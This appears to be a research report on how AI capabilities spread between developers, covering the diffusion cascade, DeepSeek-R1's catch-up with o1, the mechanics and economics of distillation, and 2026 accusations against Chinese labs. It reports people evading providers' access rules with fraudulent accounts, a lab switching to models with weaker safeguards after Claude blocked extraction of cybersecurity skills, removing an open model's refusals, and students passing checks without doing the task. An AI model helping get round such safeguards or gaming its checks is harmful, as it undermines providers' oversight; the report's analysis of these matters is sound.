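The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. If OpenAI's strongest rivals mainly needed to learn that a very large language model was worth the money, they could learn it from the public demonstrations OpenAI allowed. Withholding the weights did little to slow these rivals, but it slowed everyone who couldn't afford a training run.

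### The diffusion cascade

Smaller developers lacked more of what they needed to build such a model, and other people's publications supplied much of it. Cottier calls this process a *diffusion cascade*. At first, only one actor has a closed model. Others then publish related tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods. These make it easier for still more actors to build a similar model, even if the owner of the original releases nothing more.

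Nvidia's Megatron software played a large part in the spread of similar models after GPT-3. In 2019 Nvidia published code for an 8-billion-parameter model closely based on OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenAI never released the software it used to train GPT-3 across many chips. In April 2021 a group that included Nvidia researchers published a paper on how to combine several ways of dividing up such work, along with improved Megatron code. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BLOOM project all used this code for their own models.

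Data spread in a similar way. EleutherAI's volunteers assembled a large collection of text called the Pile and trained GPT-NeoX-20B on it. Meta then used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B.

Cottier scored the parts of a cascade from 1 to 5 by how much each had sped up diffusion so far. He gave open-source tools a 5, details accumulated from different papers a 4, and smaller open models and open datasets a 3 each. He scored the smaller models lower because papers usually described the design anyway, and a developer still had to train the large model from scratch.

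One developer can do little to stop a cascade, because other people own most of the parts. But a cascade mainly helps those who are behind. Cottier was 90% confident that publishing training code a year or more after a new model speeds up the leading developers' next models by no more than a month. Those developers already have private code that does the same job.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first *reasoning model*. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. It learns to do this through reinforcement learning, in which the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to a good result, such as a correct answer to a math problem.

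OpenAI disclosed much less about o1 than it had about GPT-3. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published graphs showing that the model's accuracy rose with more training and longer reasoning. It also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. But it withheld the algorithm, the data, the model's size and the amount of computation. It showed users only summaries of the reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

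Other developers still caught up quickly. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after OpenAI previewed o1, and the Chinese company Alibaba published a preview about a week later. Google followed in December. DeepSeek released the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview and 46 days after the full version of o1. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in late February.

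Release dates may overstate how long the work took. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of the model's announcement. This is only hearsay, but Gopher shows that a company can match a rival long before it tells anyone.

R1 nearly matched o1 but didn't quite meet Cottier's standard for a replica. It scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition; 97.3% on MATH, another set of mathematics problems; and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In its paper, DeepSeek listed o1's scores as 79.2%, 96.4% and 75.7%. R1 was about one point behind on average, which is within Cottier's two-point limit, but four points behind in science. OpenAI has also never published o1's architecture, so outsiders can't know whether R1 shares it. In Cottier's terms, R1 is best described as incremental research.

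Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1. The tenfold difference is uncertain because the o1 estimate depends on the assumptions that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning stage of training added little computation.

The estimate for R1 is easier to check. DeepSeek started from its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and which it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

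6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Over four-fifths of R1's computation therefore went into V3, an ordinary language model that DeepSeek released separately in December 2024. This is probably the main reason others took only months to match o1, but a year or two to match GPT-3. To match GPT-3, a developer had to pay for an enormous training run from scratch. By late 2024, several companies already had strong language models and only needed to work out the much cheaper second stage of training.

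DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared. In February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1, it published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1. It may have had other help, since OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI compares the effect of such announcements to the four-minute mile, because once one developer has done something, others see that they can do it too and put more effort into it. The examples and graphs that OpenAI published probably had this effect. They showed rivals which general approach worked and that more computation would improve it. DeepMind and Google had learned something similar from GPT-3 four years earlier.

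### AlphaFold 2 and Stable Diffusion

In an earlier case, rivals had only an outline of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind unveiled it in November 2020 at CASP14, a contest for such systems, and described its design only in general terms. Over about seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew roughly which kinds of component AlphaFold 2 used, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on 15 July 2021, the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared.

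RoseTTAFold came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2. On a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, it scored about 80% on the contest's proteins, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. That gap is five times the largest that Cottier allows for a replica.

Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. The team used 64 V100 chips for four weeks, and Epoch AI assumes that they ran at 30% of peak speed. It seems to use a peak of about 31 trillion operations per second per chip. With the 125 trillion that Nvidia quotes for the chip's specialised matrix units, the same calculation gives 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than AlphaFold 2. The comparison is therefore too uncertain to show that the academics needed less computation. Even the higher figure is about a fiftieth of GPT-3's, so both systems were small by the standards of language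 models, and a university team could afford a project of that size.

Cost also helps to explain how quickly image generators spread. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in April 2022. By late August, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a model with similar abilities. Cottier notes that training Stable Diffusion took about a sixth as much computation as training GPT-3, on chips up to six times as efficient for the money. By that rough calculation, training it cost about a thirty-sixth as much.

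Others took longer to match GPT-3 than o1 or AlphaFold 2, even though OpenAI had published GPT-3's architecture and training settings, while the developers of o1 and AlphaFold 2 at first gave only an outline of their methods. Four well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, and people tend to remember the cases where others caught up quickly. But these cases suggest that an expensive training run delays others more than a secret method does, at least when the method's owner has shown that it works.

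### Are the leading developers publishing less?

In late 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the top three language-model developers, in his view Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less on average than they had in the previous three years. He expected them to want to protect their lead and their commercial secrets, avoid attention from regulators, and reduce the risk that someone would misuse their work.

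The forecast has held up well. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, training compute and data, most of which the GPT-3 paper had described. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more of the industry. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they make their main models and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Companies disclosed especially little about training data and computation.

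The average fell partly because the researchers had revised the index's questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, so the last two averages aren't directly comparable. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions if it wants to. But IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models, so it has less to lose by describing its methods.

The trend in releasing weights is more mixed. Cottier was 65% confident that Google would openly release fewer of its best language models. Google has kept its main Gemini models closed but published the weights of its smaller Gemma models. In August 2025, OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2, but they were not its strongest models.

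Other companies have changed their positions on open models, some more than once. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1 appeared, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Meta's chief executive argued for open models in July 2024, but the company later appeared to back away from them. By April 2026, it was again planning to eventually offer open versions of its next models.

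Cottier was 70% confident that for the next five years, at least one developer would be able to match the best language models within a year and would want to spread what it had built. DeepSeek did both with R1 in a little over four months. It published the model's weights and a paper explaining how it had rewarded correct answers during training, so later developers could read about a working method that OpenAI had kept to itself.

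## Distillation, or training on another model's answers

In *distillation*, a developer sends questions to another model (the teacher), saves the answers and trains its own model (the student) on them. The developer can learn a good deal this way even if the teacher's weights, unlike those of DeepSeek's R1, are unpublished.

Distillation is the hardest kind of spread to describe in terms of artifacts. The teacher's owner shares none of the model's files, only the text it sells to every customer. Yet a student trained on that text can do part of what the teacher does. None of Cottier's six routes describes this well, because the student's developer has no copy of the teacher and the student tends to have a different design.

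### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google introduced the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to turn a large network into a small one that was cheaper to run, and they had full access to both.

Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "She poured the tea into the". It gives each possible next token a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

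p_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z_j ÷ T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and T is the *temperature*, normally 1. Suppose the teacher gives "cup" 70%, "mug" 25% and "bucket" 5%. An ordinary training example would contain only the word "cup", but these percentages also show that "mug" is a much better guess than "bucket". At a temperature of 2, the percentages become 54%, 32% and 14%, so the less likely words have more influence on the student.

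Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

L = a × T² × (−Σ p_i ln q_i) + (1 − a) × (−ln q_c)

Here p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and q_c is the student's probability for the correct token at temperature 1. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts compared with the correct answer. A higher temperature weakens the teacher's effect on the weights by a factor of about T², and the T² in the formula offsets this.

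If the student gives the three words probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, the first bracket equals 0.95 at a temperature of 1. It falls to its minimum, 0.75, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

The three researchers tested this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A large network misread 67 of them, and a smaller one with ordinary training misread 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it misread only 74. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once they had corrected its bias against giving that answer. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

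### Learning from the teacher's text

An outsider can't do this with a closed model, because the calculation requires the teacher's probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, at every position in the text. An API returns only the words and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely alternatives. The two models would also have to divide text into the same tokens.

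The term "distillation" now refers to a simpler method. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3, describes it in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* as a kind of synthetic data. A developer collects questions in the field it wants to improve and sends them to the teacher. The developer discards answers that are wrong or badly written, then fine-tunes the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, the same task as in pre-training.

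If the teacher writes "cup", the student's loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it writes "mug", the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Over many samples, the average loss approaches −Σ p_i ln q_i, the same quantity as in the first bracket of Hinton's formula at a temperature of 1. Each answer is a random draw from the teacher's probabilities, so a student can learn from text what it would have learned from the probabilities. The student needs far more examples this way, but anyone who can send the teacher queries can collect them.

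Long answers make up for some of this inefficiency. A worked solution to a mathematics problem shows the student model hundreds of small steps as well as the result. This is why the reasoning that a model writes before its answer is so valuable to other developers.

A small distillation project can be quite cheap. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite* describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. The researchers assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query.

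Developers can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers or to write practice problems. The student then still benefits from the teacher's judgement, although it may never be trained on the teacher's own answers.

### What the student gains

Along with R1, DeepSeek released several smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers. It built four of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI gives their scores on two sets of mathematics problems and a science test.

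| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The teacher, R1, has 671 billion parameters in total, so it takes about twenty times as much memory as the largest student, even though the two are nearly the same size in the column of active parameters.

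How much of R1's ability the students acquired depends on the test. The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% on AIME, which is harder. On GPQA, where each question has four options, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A developer that cared only about school mathematics could say that this student, which can run on a phone, was close to R1, but a developer that wanted help with chemistry could not.

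About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training, according to Epoch AI. By the usual formula, one pass over them with the 32-billion-parameter student takes

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

or about one five-thousandth of the computation behind R1. But this leaves out the cost of the student before distillation. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for this size comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as R1 took. Distillation was a cheap last step for an actor that already had a strong model.

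Distillation worked very well for that last step. DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, without any answers from R1, and reported a score of 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version.

The amount of computation that distillation saves in general is harder to estimate. Epoch AI finds that the students reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training than other models would need, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. Such a large difference suggests that the savings depend partly on which skills the training examples covered.

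Broader comparisons suggest smaller reductions in computation. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they were distilled from. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time, though mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively guesses from this limited evidence that distillation can reduce the computation needed for broad abilities several-fold, but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

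The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that teams building open models have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller model they didn't expect often works best. Answers from an unsuitable teacher can make the student worse. Developers therefore have to experiment to find out which answers help, and this takes some of the same skill as other model training.

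### Why the student still needs reinforcement learning

A student model trained only on a teacher's answers learns to continue the teacher's text. When the student makes a mistake, it can have to continue from a point that those answers rarely cover, such as halfway through a proof that started wrongly. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts, including the ones that go wrong.

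The student model has to generate those attempts itself, so a developer can't buy them through an API. Lambert points out that generating them takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning. A developer also has to build the practice problems and the programs that check the results, and keep the student from passing the checks without doing the task.

Distillation makes reinforcement learning easier to start. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem and makes 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6%, so the algorithm will usually have nothing to reinforce. If training on a teacher's answers raises the model's chance per attempt to 10%, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%.

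But a developer can get started without a teacher. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, notes that DeepSeek showed this in its original R1 paper. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only been pre-trained. R1-Zero was less polished, and its training was less efficient. A developer can also have the model make many attempts, then train it on the best ones.

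### The accusations of 2026

Distillation is an ordinary technique, and most large developers use it on their own models. The dispute is about companies that train on the output of a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers' use of model output to build competing models.

In February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and said the companies had evaded its access rules. It based the accusation on technical records of the traffic. For Moonshot, it matched those records to the public profiles of senior staff.

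Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published that September, reported much larger numbers and accused more companies. The figures cover different periods, so the totals are not directly comparable.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
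| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again, no new count |

Nobody outside Anthropic can check these counts. SCSP, an American policy organisation that is itself critical of the Chinese companies, warns in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that it relies on the provider's figures. Not all the exchanges are training data. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its own software, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

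On 8 September the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. The agencies named six companies and said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The Reuters article, from November, is based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents rather than on an American company's claims. Its reporters found that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. For instance, Alibaba researchers had published a method for using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. This review is good evidence that distillation is common, but the writers described their work openly, so the documents reveal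 little about the secret campaigns that Anthropic alleges.

The accused companies have said little, and none of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. In a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory baseless and accused Washington of double standards, on the grounds that American developers also distil Chinese models. But a US official told Reuters that at a private meeting in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitments.

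Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives more examples to support the charge of double standards. The American models Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on answers from OpenAI's models in 2023. In 2026 the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and acknowledged this only after developers found Kimi's name in the software. The Cursor example is weaker because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on. The paper also mentions that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded.

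Both sides use the word "theft" loosely. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI researchers objected to the word in July, arguing that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Opening accounts under false identities may be fraud, and training a competitor on the model's answers may break a contract, but neither would make the student model a stolen copy of the teacher.

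### Is distillation the "critical core"?

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered.

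Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot could have obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, with MiniMax obtaining most of them. Olmo 3's team had used about 20 billion for the corresponding stage of training, so this many could have made a difference. Yet DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, dozens of times as many, before any of the later stages. Token counts alone can't settle how much distillation helped, because a carefully chosen answer is worth far more in training than an average web page. Such answers still can't replace the web pages from which a model first learns language.

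Lambert may have been too dismissive in February when he considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. By his own estimate of tokens per exchange, they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, not far short of the 4 billion that sufficed to distil R1. On the other hand, DeepSeek spread them over several purposes, including grading and politically sensitive questions, and it was trying to improve a model that was already strong. If Anthropic's July count is right, DeepSeek later made about eighty times as many exchanges in two weeks, so Lambert's judgement doesn't cover those.

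Millidge also thinks people have overstated the effect of distillation. He argues that the large improvements come from reinforcement learning, and that Chinese companies could replace the answers from American models by paying Chinese experts to write out solutions, as American developers pay experts through data companies. Chinese companies distil, he says, because it is cheaper and quicker. He has some stake in the argument, since his own company distils too. Anthropic has a larger stake, since it competes with the Chinese companies and argues that their reliance on Claude shows that chip export controls work.

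Parts of the advisory are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists the teachers that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available by then, but the earliest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in late February 2025, after both models.

The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May. That would explain why they list Claude 3.7, but not why they list GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, or Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. These three models could have helped only the versions of V3 from late 2025, after the period the agencies give. A different problem is that Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The lists may well show which models the companies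 queried, but they are poor evidence of what went into a particular release.

A student model can overtake its teacher, because further training can improve it beyond what it learned by imitation. Lambert recalls that a version of Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Opus, Anthropic's larger model, and believes that much of Sonnet's strength came from distilling Opus. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as taking the opposite view, that China's developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models.

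Distillation has probably saved these companies a useful amount of money and time, especially in fields where American models were well ahead, such as agentic programming. The public evidence doesn't show that they needed it to build strong models.

### Did Claude Fable 5 help train Kimi K3?

The dispute became more specific in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote on X that the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, in developing K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes the accusation. The September advisory repeated it and said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable 5. Neither the post nor the advisory included evidence that outsiders could check.

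Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that his company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. That is too short to train one from scratch, but long enough that a last round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, which might take only days, can't be ruled out. Moonshot would have had longer if it could use Fable before the public release.

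Lambert raises a more serious objection. Developers mainly use a teacher's answers to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, then spend a long time on further training, filtering and correction. Moonshot would have received Fable's answers when most of this work was over. Lambert concludes that Fable probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

*On Kimi K3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disagrees. Its author thinks that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to the model, probably with Fable as the main source, but explains only a small part of the result. The essay adds that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's capabilities index falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If so, there is no unusual jump in performance for Fable to explain.

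Anthropic's own September report gives the accusation little support. It describes Moonshot's use of Claude at length, and says that in one ten-day sample the vast majority of requests went to Opus. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and the only distillation case it mentions that involved Fable or more powerful related models was Zhipu's. Zhipu gave up on Fable because of the model's safeguards. The agencies may have seen evidence that Anthropic lacks or has not published.

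The evidence that K3 learned from some version of Claude is stronger. Users report that it sometimes introduces itself as Claude. By itself this proves little, because a model can pick up the name from the many chatbot conversations on the web. *Some models don't identify with their official name* found that 38 of 102 models misnamed themselves.

*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that open models often began to call themselves GPT or Claude after they were fine-tuned on answers from teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions and removed every answer that named a model or a developer. A student can therefore pick up its teacher's identity from style alone, much as Hinton's network learned about 3s from pictures of other digits. Even if a developer deletes every mention of "Claude" from its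 training data, its model may still claim to be Claude.

Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained on its answers. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it?* found that K3's default behaviour matched Claude's on a set of safety tests. The other Western frontier models in the comparison also matched Claude, so K3 did not necessarily get this behaviour from Claude. Because K3's weights are public, anyone can train away its refusals.

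Moonshot probably trained K3 partly on text from Claude, most likely from Opus. The claim about Fable remains unproven, and the dates make it unlikely that Fable contributed much.

### What providers do about it, and what it costs their users

The most common defence is to hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI did this with o1 from the start. Google initially showed Gemini's reasoning but quickly stopped, which Lambert attributes to fear of distillation, and Claude now summarises its reasoning too. A summary gives a student model less to imitate, but it also makes the reasoning harder for honest users to check. Someone who asks why a model rejected a line of proof can't tell whether the summary left out the faulty step. Researchers also lose material, since some early studies of how models reason relied on Gemini's full output.

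Providers also look for suspicious patterns, such as huge numbers of similar requests about one narrow skill. A university group that uses a model to sort 50,000 survey answers may produce a similar pattern. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 innocent users. Real detectors may do much better, and Anthropic says it blocks requests only when it is confident, but providers don't publish their error rates.

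False alarms matter more when the provider doesn't tell the user. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies that suspect distillation to make their answers less useful for training by altering them subtly. A customer suspected by mistake would then pay for worse answers without knowing it. If the provider openly blocks the account instead, the customer can at least appeal or go elsewhere.

Identity checks avoid some of this guesswork, but they reduce users' privacy. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of abuse, and bans those who don't. It has also tightened verification for its student, security research and start-up programmes, because people had often used them to set up false accounts. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from changing the parts of a conversation that lead up to Claude's reasoning. Developers who edit long conversations for ordinary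 reasons, such as saving money, have to work around the restriction.

A provider can also keep its best model from the general public. Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only selected customers can use. Restricting access protects the model, but it excludes nearly everyone who might have benefited from it, and the provider loses the revenue they would have brought. For that reason, Lambert expects no leading developer to give up its API.

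Even a good defence may only send the distiller to another provider. Anthropic says that when Fable's safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to learn the model's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu's staff turned to an older Claude model and to a rival American company's best model, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. The large American developers now share information about such campaigns, which should make switching harder. But if one company wrongly suspects a customer, that customer could also have trouble with the others.

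None of these measures covers open-weight teachers. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, and anyone with enough chips can run the model privately and collect as much of its reasoning as they like. Lambert suggests open models may be easier to learn from than closed ones, because developers can modify and experiment with them. A company that lost all access to Claude and GPT would lack the best teachers in some fields but could still download several good ones.

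## Who can build advanced AI once artifacts spread

Someone who obtains a model's weights can use or modify the model without being able to build one like it. Using, modifying and building a model take very different resources, though people often treat "access to AI" as one thing.

| Ability | Artifacts needed | Compute needed | Skills needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a model | Weights and inference code, or just an API account | Enough memory to hold the weights | Setting up ordinary software |
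| Modifying a model | Weights, training code, new examples | One chip for a small adapter; over a hundred to retrain all of a very large model | Choosing examples, running the training, checking the result |
| Building a frontier model | Data, methods and training code; other models' answers help | Large data centres, for experiments as well as the final run | A team that has trained large models before and can solve problems nobody has written about |

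### What it costs to run or change a model

In his 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated the cost of using a GPT-3-like model at scale. Generating as much text as 1% of all tweets for a year would have cost about $160,000 in computing and $250,000 in labour. Running a coding assistant for a million programmers would have cost about $2 million in computing. He put the largest viable deployment at $2.6 million, or about 20% of the model's development cost (90% interval 10% to 68%). These last figures cover only computing and are very rough.

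He thought hundreds to thousands of people had the money and skill to run such a model themselves, although only well-funded companies and their partners had built one by then. But his 20% figure is a poor guide to the largest services of 2026, which have hundreds of millions of users.

A single user can now run a strong open-weight model cheaply. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same number of tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. AISI ran these two models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

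An actor that doesn't want any provider to see its queries needs its own hardware. Just loading Kimi K3 takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap* (July 2026). Such a server usually has eight chips, so at an assumed rent of $5 per chip per hour, it would cost $40 an hour, or about $350,000 for a year of continuous use. A medium-sized company could afford that, and a hobbyist could rent the server for an afternoon.

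Modifying a model of this size is harder. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips have to hold the latest adjustments and running averages of earlier ones as well as the weights. Training all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's parameters this way would take about 45 terabytes, the combined memory of more than 150 B300s. Training an adapter takes far less memory, but the chips must still hold the original weights. Florian Brand, of the AI company Prime Intellect, expected that fine-tuning Kimi K3 at all would take a lot of engineering.

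Companies that can adapt an open-weight model can get a good product without training one from scratch. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that Cursor's coding model, which is built on Chinese open weights, is much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Cursor needed its own data and engineers, but Moonshot, which developed the open weights, had already done the most expensive stage of training.

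### Does spreading artifacts bring more actors to the frontier?

The argument that it does needs four premises:

1. Actors outside the leading laboratories can get the relevant models, code, data and methods.
2. Their lack of these artifacts was what kept them from the frontier.
3. They already have chips and experienced staff, or can buy them.
4. The leaders don't pull further ahead while the others catch up.

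Artifacts reach outsiders, but the newest ones often don't. The leading developers keep their best weights private and publish less about their methods than they did in 2020. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that new algorithms were increasingly staying inside these companies. Outsiders got them mainly through leaks, employees changing jobs, or their own research.

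In Cottier's case studies, most of the insights were public, but most actors lacked chips and engineers. The studies therefore give little support to the claim that artifacts were the scarce input. They don't show that insights are unimportant, since a lack of insights might well have become the main obstacle if OpenAI and others had kept theirs secret.

Google and DeepMind are the best evidence that information can bring an actor to the frontier, since they needed little more than the publicity about GPT-3 to build better models. But they already had everything else they needed, and few other actors do.

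Companies trying to join the leading open-model developers can all download the same weights, datasets and papers. Lambert and Brand count seven or eight Chinese companies and a growing number of American ones releasing capable models, so artifacts, money and talent together have enlarged the field. But in July 2026 they placed only Moonshot and Zhipu in the top group of open developers, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and perhaps MiniMax close behind. They placed no American company in either group, although several had raised a lot of money. Lambert thinks these companies are discovering how much institutional expertise it takes to train a model that people actually use.

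Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but are limited by compute. Anthropic has a stake in this conclusion, but Cottier's findings on an earlier generation of models are consistent with it.

### Can artifacts make up for a tenfold gap in compute?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers whether a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can reach the frontier by using that compute more efficiently. To narrow the gap, a method has to help the developer with less compute more than it helps the rival, because if both double their efficiency, the gap is still tenfold.

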